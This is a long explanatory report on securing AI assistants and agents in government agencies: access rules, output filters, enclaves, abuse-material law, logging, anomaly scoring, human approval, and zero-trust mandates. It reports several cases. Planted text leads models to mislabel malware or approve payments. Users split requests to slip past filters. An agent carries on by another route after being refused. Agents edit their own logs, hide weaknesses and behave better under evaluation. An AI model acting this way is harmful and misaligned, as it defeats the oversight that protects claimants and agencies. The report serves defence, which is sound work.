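The release rule protects secrets, but malware and weapons instructions can do harm no matter who receives them, and labels may not catch them. A model can write malicious code from what it learned in training, without opening any restricted file, so the code would carry no restrictive label.

An output filter, usually a classifier or a second language model, checks the meaning of each answer for such material before release. Like the filters at upload, it misses some harmful text and flags some harmless text. At a benefits agency, most of its alarms would probably be false because harmful answers should be rare.

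Some of these mistakes are hard to avoid because the same text can be harmful or useful. A summary of a claimant's medical evidence may have to describe an overdose, and a program that searches a network for weak passwords can help either a security team or a thief. A user can also spread a dangerous request over several conversations so that a filter that checks each answer separately doesn't detect it.

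Limits on destinations and formats can be enforced without judging what the output means. If the assistant writes malware in an environment with no outside connection, the malware cannot reach another computer as long as the boundary holds, even if no filter recognises it. The benefits agency can also restrict the assistant, which does not need to produce programs for its work, to plain text and standard letters. The gateway would then reject every program, whether or not it was harmful.

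These limits do not stop a user from reading weapons instructions on screen and copying them down. To prevent this, the agency has to rely on the model's refusal training, the output filter and control over who may use the assistant. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several layers of protection, from fixed rules to machine-learning filters. *Agent libOS* lets a classifier block a release or refer it to a person, but never approve one, so a classifier that misses something harmful cannot allow a release that the fixed rules forbid.

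## How can officials lawfully use AI on illegal or dangerous material?

Paying pensions doesn't require malware, weapons instructions or abuse images, so the benefits assistant can do without them. Other officials have to work with this material. A malware analyst wants to know what a program found on a ministry's server does. A weapons specialist has to judge whether a suspect's notes would produce a working device. A detective may have 80,000 pictures from one seized laptop, and a model that sorts them could spare her from looking at most of them.

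Filters that block everyone would stop officials from doing this work. Exempting a whole agency would be unsafe, because the exemption would also cover a curious officer with no relevant case and anyone who stole a login. The material can also contain a prompt injection, such as text planted in a malware sample to make the model label the program harmless.

An agency can usually hold malware and weapons notes lawfully, so its main task is to contain them. It needs legal authority before handling abuse images, even if its policy decision point allows access.

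### Access for a role, a case and a purpose

Under purpose-based access, the decision point checks why someone wants the material as well as who they are. Each case has a list of purposes for which staff may use its files, and every request must state one of them. A stated purpose is weak evidence by itself, since a dishonest officer can pick one that is allowed. It is harder to fake if the system checks it against records the officer does not control, such as the warrant and the list of people assigned to the case.

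Officials do this work in a separate enclave, using a copy of the model that runs on the agency's own hardware. The enclave has no general-purpose way to export data. A malware analyst can send out a sample's hash and the web addresses it contacts, but not its code. A weapons specialist can send out a finding that a set of notes is credible without including the steps that make it credible.

A second person approves sensitive requests, so a dishonest officer needs an accomplice or a careless colleague to get one approved. The approver should come from outside the team and see the exact request. The system also records who made the request, for which case and purpose, who approved it, which version of the model ran and what it produced. For abuse images, the record should identify files by hash or number, because storing the images in the log would create more illegal copies.

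Some tools let officials get an answer about material without seeing it. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the law of that name, describes a scanner that border officers use on phones and laptops. It checks a device against a police database of known abuse images in about 15 seconds. The officer gets an alert if there is a match but does not see the picture, and the scanner does not download files or look for anything else. It misses new images, so an investigator looking for unknown victims needs wider access.

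### One request granted and one refused

Suppose a photo-storage company reports a customer, and US police obtain a warrant and seize his laptop. The detective wants to identify the children in the pictures.

1. She logs in from a terminal inside the enclave, opens the case and gives her purpose as identifying victims. She asks the model to group the pictures by the room they show.
2. The decision point confirms that she is a trained investigator, that she is assigned to the case, and that the warrant covers this laptop and this purpose.
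3. A supervisor from another team reads the request, including which files and which tool it involves, and approves it.
4. The system starts a fresh copy of the model that can read only those files and has no outside connection.
5. The model returns groups of file numbers with short descriptions. The detective sees blurred previews and opens a picture only when she has to.
6. The model's access ends with the job. A written report can leave the enclave after review, but the pictures stay.

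In one group, a child's jumper has a school badge too blurred to read. The detective asks to send 12 of the pictures to a commercial AI service that sharpens images.

| Check | Group the pictures by room | Send 12 pictures to an outside service |
|---|---|---|
| Is she a trained investigator? | Yes | Yes |
| Is she assigned to the case? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the purpose match the warrant? | Yes | Yes |
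| Do the pictures stay in the enclave? | Yes | No |
| May every recipient lawfully hold them? | Yes | No |
| Result | Supervisor approves | Blocked |

The system refuses to send the pictures out, even though the detective has a good reason for both requests. The supervisor cannot override the refusal, because otherwise two people who both want to help the child could agree to break the law.

The refusal may leave the child in danger. The police force can install a sharpening tool inside the enclave, or let a reviewer release a crop that shows only the badge. Its lawyers should decide in advance whether releasing such a crop is lawful, so that the detective does not have to wait for an answer.

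### Reporting and keeping abuse material in the United States

The main federal rules are in section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, which PolicyRisk's *§2258A Reporting Requirements of Providers* reproduces. They apply to "providers", which are broadly companies that run online communication, storage or processing services. An AI supplier that handles the public's uploads may well be a provider.

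A provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent abuse material must report it to NCMEC, the national clearing house, as soon as reasonably possible. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer. For later failures, the maximum fines rise to $1 million and $850,000.

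However, the section does not require a provider to search for such material. Comparing uploads with lists of known images is voluntary under this law, and a supplier that never searches will have much less to report. An agency that wants its supplier to scan uploads therefore has to require it in the contract.

After reporting, the provider must preserve the contents of the report for a year, along with any reasonably accessible related files that may give context. In the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), Congress raised this period from 90 days. A supplier that treated a reported image like a spilled document and deleted every copy would destroy evidence it has to keep. The provider may keep the material longer only to reduce or prevent online child sexual exploitation.

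The provider must also store the material securely and limit staff access to what the preservation duty requires, which makes least privilege a requirement of criminal law. The section does not address whether a provider may run an AI model over the preserved files, so a provider should get legal advice before doing so.

The law also controls who receives the material next:

- **NCMEC** passes reports to law enforcement agencies. Congress last amended the section in December 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, so that NCMEC also passes on any supplemental data.
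- **Police** may share information from a report with their own staff, prosecutors and certain others who need it for their duties. A defendant's lawyer may receive information under separate limits.
- **Providers** may receive information from the police if they need it to respond to legal process, such as a warrant. This permission does not cover images.
- **Vendors that NCMEC hires** have some protection from lawsuits and prosecution, which they lose if they are negligent or commit other misconduct.

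The detective's pictures came from a seized laptop rather than an NCMEC report, so the police would need some other legal authority to send them to a commercial service. The rule on providers suggests that Congress did not want providers to receive images from the police merely for helping with an investigation.

The 2024 Act requires NCMEC's vendors to minimise the number of employees who can access the images, encrypt the images in storage and in transit, have an independent security audit every year and promptly fix any problems it identifies. These duties do not automatically apply to a company that supplies AI to a police force, but the force could copy them into its contract.

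The benefits agency is probably not a provider when it receives claimants' evidence, and it has no investigative reason to keep an abuse image. It needs an agreed procedure for referring such images to the police, and staff who know not to forward them to colleagues for a second opinion.

### Testing AI models in Britain

British law bans making or possessing child sexual abuse images, including wholly synthetic ones. Developers who prompted a model to test whether it would produce such an image therefore risked committing a crime if it did. According to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, most companies relied on indirect and imperfect methods instead.

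Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to specified offences. The defence would cover testing whether a technology can produce prohibited material, and investigating whether someone has built or adapted it for that purpose. The specified offences include some involving extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent.

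Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects a tester only after Parliament has approved the regulations and ministers have then authorised that tester. A developer without that authorisation should assume the ordinary offences still apply.

The same Act creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a program built or adapted to generate abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence was not yet in force in July 2026. It has separate defences for people investigating crime, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom, but anyone charged would have to prove that a defence applied, whereas authorised testers would have permission before they started.

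The planned scheme follows least privilege quite closely. AISI expects ministers to authorise a small number of organisations. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks abuse images online. The conditions of authorisation are meant to stop material leaking, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing. Ministers can also suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

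The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the plan but wants testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Under a voluntary scheme, a careless developer need not apply. But if every developer had to run its own tests, many more companies would create and handle illegal images. The government could meet much of the charity's concern without that drawback by requiring developers to submit their models to a few authorised testers.

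Even thorough testing before release has limits. AISI notes that offenders will keep trying to misuse models after release, particularly those they can download and run on their own machines.

### Limits set by the supplier

A model may still refuse a request from an official who has legal authority and the right permissions. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model generally cannot verify that the person asking how a piece of malware works is a government analyst. Suppliers also set contract terms and may run their own filters.

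Some suppliers relax these limits for governments. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers, and said the models refused less often when working with classified information. Anthropic's policies had also allowed it to agree wider terms of use with selected government customers, for example to let them analyse foreign intelligence.

A model that refuses less often is more useful to the analyst, but also to anyone who takes over the analyst's account. The policy decision point therefore has to control access to that model as well as to the files. An agency could keep the ordinary model for most staff and allow use of the less restricted one only inside the enclave, for an approved case.

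### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The supplier's terms add another list of permitted actions to the intersection rule, so an action goes ahead only if the law, the agency and the supplier all allow it. In 2026, the US defence department and Anthropic fought over whether the supplier should have such a list.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It loosened its terms for national security use but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

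On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that using Anthropic's Claude models in Pentagon systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also stop defence contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work.

The department argues that the government should decide how it uses the tools it buys, within the law, because a contractor does not answer to voters and a commander may not be able to wait while lawyers argue over whether an operation breaches a company's terms. The department also feared that Anthropic might change Claude so that it no longer performed tasks the department considered authorised under the contract. That fear has a technical basis, because a customer cannot easily tell from a model's weights what an update has changed.

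Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A supplier can reasonably decline to sell its product for some purposes, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. "Lawful" may also be a weak limit where the law was written before AI made a practice easy. For example, software can now combine lawfully obtained records into a detailed account of someone's life. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in court that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the Pentagon's powers and was unconstitutional.

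The department had used two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful. She held that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI use, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

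The September ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude, but it did not require Anthropic to drop its two prohibitions or settle whether they were good policy. The department's strongest argument concerns changes to the model. An agency can accept a supplier's terms and still partly guard against such changes by keeping a fixed version of the model on its own hardware and testing every update before installing it. The fixed version might also refuse an essential task, so the agency should test for that before signing the contract.

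### Who writes the rules, and who can inspect them

A policy decision point can apply a bad rule perfectly. The detective's request passed through rules from several sources, some of them much easier to inspect than others:

| Rule | Who writes it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | The legislature | Anyone |
| Conditions for a British AI tester | Ministers, in regulations or individual authorisations | Anyone, if they are in regulations; otherwise it depends on what ministers publish |
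| The supplier's contract terms | The supplier and the agency | Both parties, and a court if they sue |
| Refusals trained into the model | The supplier | Nobody directly, though testers can sample them |
| The enclave's access policy | The agency | The agency's auditors, and any outside body with the right to see it |

The British scheme leaves important details to officials. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that authorisations and their conditions will not go through Parliament. The government argues that the conditions will be technical and that it must be able to change authorisations quickly as AI develops. This is a fair reason not to hold a vote on each tester, but it does not justify keeping the conditions secret. Ministers could publish most of them and withhold only the details that would help an offender.

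Refusals trained into a model are harder to inspect than written rules. A court can interpret the wording of a contract that bans mass surveillance, but a model may refuse a request phrased one way and accept it phrased another. Firm prohibitions therefore belong in the access policy.

Under an "any lawful use" clause, someone still has to interpret the rules, and more of that work falls to the government's own lawyers, whose advice may be secret. An inspector with the right clearance and no role in the investigations could check how those lawyers apply the law. The inspector would need the text of the policy in force on each date and a record of both approved and refused requests. The refusals could show whether the policy was blocking legitimate work, such as the detective's attempt to read the school badge.

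## How is misuse noticed and stopped after access has been granted?

Suppose the woman who fled a violent partner has a claim with the benefits agency, and her caseworker is a friend of that partner. The caseworker asks the assistant to summarise her file for a routine review, reads her new address on the screen and passes it to the partner by phone, which no gateway can block. The policy decision point correctly approves the caseworker's request, because his login is genuine, the case is his and the review needs the address.

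An agent can misuse permitted access too, as in the procurement scenario, where an attacker steered an agent into approving payments. In both cases the purpose is wrong, and a rule about files and recipients cannot detect that. The agency therefore has to keep checking after it grants access, by recording what people and agents do, looking for behaviour that does not fit the job, and restricting access when it finds any. Some harm may already have happened by then, so the agency has to detect misuse and respond quickly.

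### What to record

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists what a useful log should contain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would have an entry for the caseworker's request look roughly like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| User and agent | Caseworker 212, through copy 88 of the assistant |
| Purpose | Summarise claim 4417 for a review |
| Authority | Token for claim 4417, read only, expires at 10:05 |
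| Delegation | Caseworker to assistant, no further agents |
| Tool call | Read case file, with sensitive details removed from the entry |
| Data read | Income and address fields of file 4417 |
| Decision | Allowed under rule 31, no approval needed |

The log entry for an agent's call has to show the delegation chain at the time of the call, because the final token may not reveal which agents passed the work along. Recording how each piece of data influenced later steps takes the most resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that logs include the plans an agent rejected. Investigators should treat such reasoning as a lead, not as proof.

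The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that these logs grow very large and repetitive, and that some tools act outside the area an agency monitors. An agency that uses such tools therefore needs the tools' own records as well as the gateway's.

### Keeping the agent away from the log

An agent that writes its own log can leave out a theft or describe it as routine work. The enforcement point should write each entry as it handles the call, and the agent should have no permission to change the log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want a person to review any request to delete log records before it is carried out.

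A hash chain makes tampering visible. The logging software calculates a hash for each new record *r*ᵢ from the record and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

If someone alters an old record in a hash-chained log, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. An attacker who controls the log server could recalculate them all, so the agency should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system. The chain cannot restore a deleted record or show that a record was true when the software wrote it.

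In many real cases of token misuse, logs were the only way to discover the intrusion, according to NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), the draft of the token guidelines that were finalised in September 2026.

### Scoring unusual behaviour

Monitoring software learns what is normal for a person or an agent, such as which tools they use, in what order and on which records. It then scores how far new behaviour departs from that baseline. A simple score is

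*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ

where *x* is today's count, μ is the usual average and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count normally varies. If a caseworker usually opens 40 files a day with a standard deviation of 8, a day with 120 files scores 10, which deserves attention.

The violent man's friend opened one file, so his score is normal. The agency might catch him with a more specific comparison, such as whether he opened the address again after finishing the review. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend flagging differences between an AI agent's stated intent and its actions, and the same test works for people. But a careful insider who looks once, during a real review, may leave nothing unusual to find. In that case, the log mainly helps investigators find out who had seen the address.

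Software that learns its baseline during an attack may treat the attack as normal. A baseline can also become outdated when a new version of the model suddenly changes how an agent behaves. If misuse is rare, most alarms will be false, for the same reason as with upload filters, so an alarm based on weak evidence should trigger only a mild response.

### Withdrawing access

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest giving each agent a trust score that falls when it behaves oddly, and using rules to cut its permissions automatically. The benefits agency could first slow the assistant down, then hide address fields, then suspend it and revoke its credentials.

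Revoking a credential can be slow, because a token normally works until it expires, even if an administrator has disabled the account. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes a proposal for a list of revoked tokens that services could check, but the proposal expired without becoming a standard.

Microsoft's login system notifies some services when an account changes, so that they can refuse an access token before it expires. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, notification is nearly immediate but can take up to 15 minutes. A change to someone's group membership can take a day to reach the services unless an administrator also revokes the person's sessions. A caseworker who moves teams in the morning might therefore keep access to the old team's files until the next day.

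### How many records an agent can reach

The benefits assistant can open only one case per job, but some agents need many. An agent that looks for duplicate claims, for example, has to compare thousands of records. If someone hijacks it, the number of records it can reach is

*E* = *r* × (*d* + *w*)

where *r* is the number of records it reads per second, *d* is the time until the agency notices, and *w* is the time until the credential stops working. Suppose the agent reads 50 records a second and the agency notices at once. If nobody can recall the credential for 15 minutes, the agent can reach 50 × 900 = 45,000 records. With a credential that expires after 60 seconds, it can reach 3,000.

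| Time until the credential stops working | 50 records a second | Limit of 10 records a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 3,000 | 10 |
| 5 minutes | 15,000 | 50 |
| 15 minutes | 45,000 | 150 |
| 1 hour | 180,000 | 600 |

The five-minute row matches the example token lifetime in IETF's *Txn-Tokens* (2024), an early draft of the Transaction Tokens specification. Microsoft's default lifetime is one hour for tokens that do not use its notification system.

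Short-lived credentials help much less if the agency is slow to notice misuse, because the agent keeps renewing them. If detection takes ten minutes, the agent with the 60-second credential reaches 33,000 records instead of 3,000. A rate limit reduces the loss both before detection and afterward, until the last credential expires. In this example, it would hold the total to 110 records.

A limit on how fast an agent can read data has to count records, since a single query can return thousands. It also has to cover all copies of the agent together, or an attacker could get around it by starting a hundred copies. But a strict limit also slows legitimate work, and at ten records a minute, a search for duplicate claims would take more than eight hours to read 5,000 records. The agency could run that search with a separate agent that has a higher limit but cannot send anything out, and keep the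 strict limit for agents that write to the public.

### When a person should approve

Some actions do too much damage for the agency to rely on noticing them afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise classifying actions in advance by their likely impact and whether they can be reversed. For the benefits assistant, stopping a payment or changing a claimant's bank details would need approval, but reading the open case would not. The agent should have no influence over which actions need approval, because planted text could lead it to act without asking.

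Approval protects claimants only if the approver pays attention. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now approve 97% of its permission requests, up from 93%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). To test how carefully people review such requests, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

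An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six of the commands it allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic published these figures while making the automated check its default. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

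The check also does worse on subtler cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which it missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. Often it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

People outside the software industry did better in Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but still let many overreaching actions through. In the study, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of the seven. A second group saw only the actions that a model referred to them. The model referred all seven, and the group approved 46% of them.

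A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money. They blocked only about 40%, because they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then usually said yes. Not every approval was a mistake, since people might have wanted some of the extra actions, such as buying $12 travel insurance. Yan added people to the third group after the random assignment had ended, which makes that group's result less certain.

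Clearer requests may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of at most 18 actions, while Anthropic's testers saw computer commands, often after dozens of others. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions went ahead on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining its effect.

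A caseworker should therefore see few requests, and each should describe the result, such as "Stop Mrs Khan's payments from Monday." *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that requests also show whether the action can be undone. The agency could copy Anthropic's experiment and occasionally insert a harmless fake request that staff should refuse, to test whether approval still works.

A refusal has to block more than a single call, because the agent may try another way to do the same thing. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a software worker described refusing several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. Anthropic's check stops the agent and calls in a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A benefits agency would be safer blocking the outcome itself, so that an agent refused permission to stop a payment cannot stop it by closing the claim.

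### What NIST's proof shows

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev about guardrails, the rules and filters meant to block forbidden prompts. The proof adapts Gödel's 1931 result that no fixed set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. NIST concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every attack, and it presents the proof as support for monitoring AI systems continuously and updating their defences.

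Vassilev (2025) assumes in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that prompts can be any length and that a "checker" confirms a statement only when it is true and the checker can verify a proof of it. The argument is about statements of the form "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to one makes a longer one.
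2. Only a finite number of programs are *n* bits or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and proofs, and output the first prompt that the checker confirmed.
4. That program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount of code. For large *n*, it is shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the statement it has just confirmed.

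The checker can therefore never confirm the statement, even though it is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts. Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which limit prompt length.

The proof does not establish NIST's broader conclusion. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without confirming it. The theorem also applies to the checker of a system that refuses every prompt, even though no attack would get through that system. NIST's conclusion may still be right for any filter that lets useful requests through, but the better evidence for it is that attackers who adapt keep getting past real filters.

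The proof also gives no reason to doubt access rules. Vassilev counts role-based access among the guardrails, but applies the result to systems containing information that someone might extract through prompts. A rule that a token for claim 4417 opens only file 4417 can be enforced by comparing two numbers, without interpreting language. No prompt can make a model reveal a file it never received. Vassilev also counts monitoring as a guardrail, so if the theorem showed that access rules were unreliable, it would show the same for monitoring.

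NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. Anthropic took a similar approach with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that attacked Anthropic's automated check. In a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened check caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

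### Logs as a store of secrets

Critics of detailed logging argue that prompt logs copy the data the access rules protect, so an attacker who reads the logs may not need access to the case database.

The agency can limit the sensitive data in its logs by recording that someone read the address field of file 4417 without copying the address. This record shows who saw the address, but investigators who suspect a planted instruction need the full prompts. The agency could keep those in a separate encrypted store and require two people to approve opening them for a named incident. If it kept them for only 30 days, investigators would lack the text for any attack discovered after that.

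Logs also let the agency watch its staff. They show how fast each caseworker works, when she stops and what she asks the assistant, which might include a question about her own illness. The agency can bar managers from the logs, ban their use for judging performance, and record every search that security staff make in them. It still has to monitor caseworkers, because monitoring only the agents would miss the caseworker who passed on the address. It should tell staff what it records and why.

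### When the central system fails

Zero trust concentrates decisions in a few systems, which makes those systems valuable targets. NIST describes how foreign attackers used one stolen signing key to forge tokens and take more than 60,000 emails from a single US agency. The key should have worked only for the supplier's commercial customers, but a fault in the checks let it open government accounts too. Short-lived tokens don't stop this, because attackers who hold the key can make new ones.

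The draft would require special hardware to protect signing keys on all but the lowest-risk federal systems. It would also limit each key to the smallest practical group of customers. It recommends that cloud suppliers replace a key at least every 30 days if they use it for several customers. These measures make keys harder to steal and limit what a stolen key can open, but the agency still depends on its supplier to apply them correctly.

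The central decision point can also fail. When it does, agents should stop, because allowing requests without a check would give attackers a reason to knock it offline. But a benefits agency cannot stop paying people whenever a server fails, so it can run several copies of the decision point in different places and let caseworkers handle urgent payments through a separate, closely logged procedure while the agents are stopped.

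Shorter credential lifetimes make outages worse. If every agent has to renew its credential each minute and the system that issues them fails, all agents stop within about a minute. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made services less reliable without eliminating the risk. With its notification system, tokens can last up to 28 hours, so work can continue through an outage, but safety then depends on the notification arriving. If it never arrived, an agent reading 50 records a second could read about five million before its token expired, so the rate limit has to keep working when the central system fails.

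## What do governments require, and how far have they got?

In the United States, civilian agencies such as the benefits agency must follow laws, presidential orders and memoranda from the White House budget office. They usually have to follow guidance from technical bodies such as NIST only when a law or order makes it compulsory. The binding rules do little to limit what an AI agent can access, and most of the detailed instructions on agents are only advice.

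### Orders to US civilian agencies

In May 2021, President Joe Biden ordered federal agencies to plan a move to zero trust. In January 2022, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-22-09, which set goals for agencies to meet by September 2024. Staff had to use phishing-resistant logins, and agencies had to encrypt traffic inside their own networks and keep a complete list of their devices. The memorandum came out ten months before ChatGPT, and its goals concern people, devices and ordinary applications.

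The budget office dealt with AI separately in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21. It gave agencies a year to meet minimum standards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

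An assistant that recommends stopping someone's benefits would probably count as high-impact. One that only formats letters probably would not, but it could still leak a woman's address if its account can open every file. The standards focus on decisions about people, so they do not address this risk.

If the agency rents its AI from a cloud supplier, the service generally also needs approval under FedRAMP, a federal programme that Congress made law in December 2022. FedRAMP reviews a cloud service's security once, so that agencies do not each have to repeat the whole review. The review covers the supplier's service, but the agency still decides what its assistant may open. The agency could therefore run the quick design, with one account that reads every case file, on an approved cloud.

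### The Pentagon's 2027 deadline

In the defence act for fiscal 2022, Congress required the defence department to develop a zero-trust strategy and reference architecture. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the department had generally complied, though it had not finished its policies for weapon systems and some other equipment. The department also set itself a deadline of 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal 2027, for all its components to reach "target level".

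In January 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the department, published guidelines for getting there. According to NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), the department's strategy contains 152 activities, and target level requires 91 of them. The NSA sorts these into three phases:

| Phase | Activities | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 14 | Find out what data, applications, devices and users the organisation has |
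| Phase One | 36 | Build a secure foundation |
| Phase Two | 41 | Begin to connect the separate zero-trust tools |

The activities include listing all users, refusing access by default, labelling data, dividing networks into small segments, and learning how each user normally behaves. Components must meet the deadline, but they can adapt the NSA's phases to their own systems.

The other 61 activities make up the advanced level. Resnick (2025), of the Pentagon's zero-trust office, gives fiscal 2032 as the date for ordinary IT systems to reach it. Operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, has provisional dates of 2030 for the target level and 2033 for the advanced level.

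Many target-level activities would help an agency control AI. A retrieval system can use data labels to exclude passages, and small network segments limit where a hijacked agent can go. But none of the 91 activity titles mentions AI agents, and the only one that mentions machine learning is about using it to label data. The NSA applies zero trust to "non-person entities", a category that can include agents, but a component could probably complete all 91 activities without deciding what an agent may do after it reads an email from a stranger.

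### The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026

The joint guidance on agents fills some of that gap, but it is not binding. Six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries signed it: the Australian Signals Directorate, the NSA and CISA from the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of Britain and New Zealand.

The agencies sort the risks into five classes:

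| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or someone steals its identity | An email assistant can write to any inbox |
| Design and configuration | Someone sets the system up insecurely | An outdated list lets an agent run commands it should not |
| Behaviour | An agent acts in ways its owner did not intend | An agent hides a security weakness it has found |
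| Structural | Links between agents and tools spread a fault | An agent picks a bad tool because its description is persuasive |
| Accountability | Investigators cannot work out what caused an action | Several agents each keep part of the record of a wrong payment |

The classes overlap, since someone who steals an agent's key gains its privileges and makes the logs misleading. They are still useful as a checklist, because an agency that looked only at privileges would miss most of the table.

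In the behaviour class, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation. This matters for the binding US rules because M-25-21 relies partly on testing before use, and an agency learns less from a test if the agent behaves better during it. Limits on access do not have this weakness, because a gateway blocks a forbidden call whether or not the agent detects a test.

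The agencies mainly advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest looking for solutions that don't need an agent, such as dropping a process that has little value. If the benefits agency asks for the same payslip on two forms, abolishing one form is safer than having an agent compare the two forms.

The advice fits poorly with the rest of the document. The agencies acknowledge that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence and critical infrastructure, and many of their recommendations would be excessive for an agent that did only harmless work. They evidently expect some readers to give agents riskier work than they advise.

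### What agencies are deploying

The Pentagon's use of AI has grown considerably since December 2025, when it opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports figures that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, gave in September. Some 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. When the second Trump administration began, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI.

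*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher number from another official. A portal's weekly users cannot outnumber its total users, so either the officials counted differently or one figure was out of date. Either way, the portal reaches more than half the workforce.

The portal offers Google's Gemini and, since August, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The department approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). More than 100,000 personnel also use the Maven Smart System, a separate military AI platform.

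Staff have also built their own agents on GenAI.mil. A senior official put the number at 100,000 earlier in 2026. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a later page sponsored by Google, puts it at more than half a million, but Google supplies the tool for building them and has an interest in a large number. Even with 100,000 agents, one person would need about nine years to check their permissions by hand at ten minutes each. The department therefore needs limits that apply automatically to every agent, whoever builds it.

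The department could have reached these totals while following the May advice. Many of the agents may do nothing riskier than reformat slides, but outsiders can't tell unless the department publishes what the agents can open and change. But GenAI.mil runs on a network for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive by definition. Mazol also said that the department would put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks, and into special access programmes, which restrict their information even further. He was talking about models, not specifically agents, but the plan makes sensitive uses much more likely.

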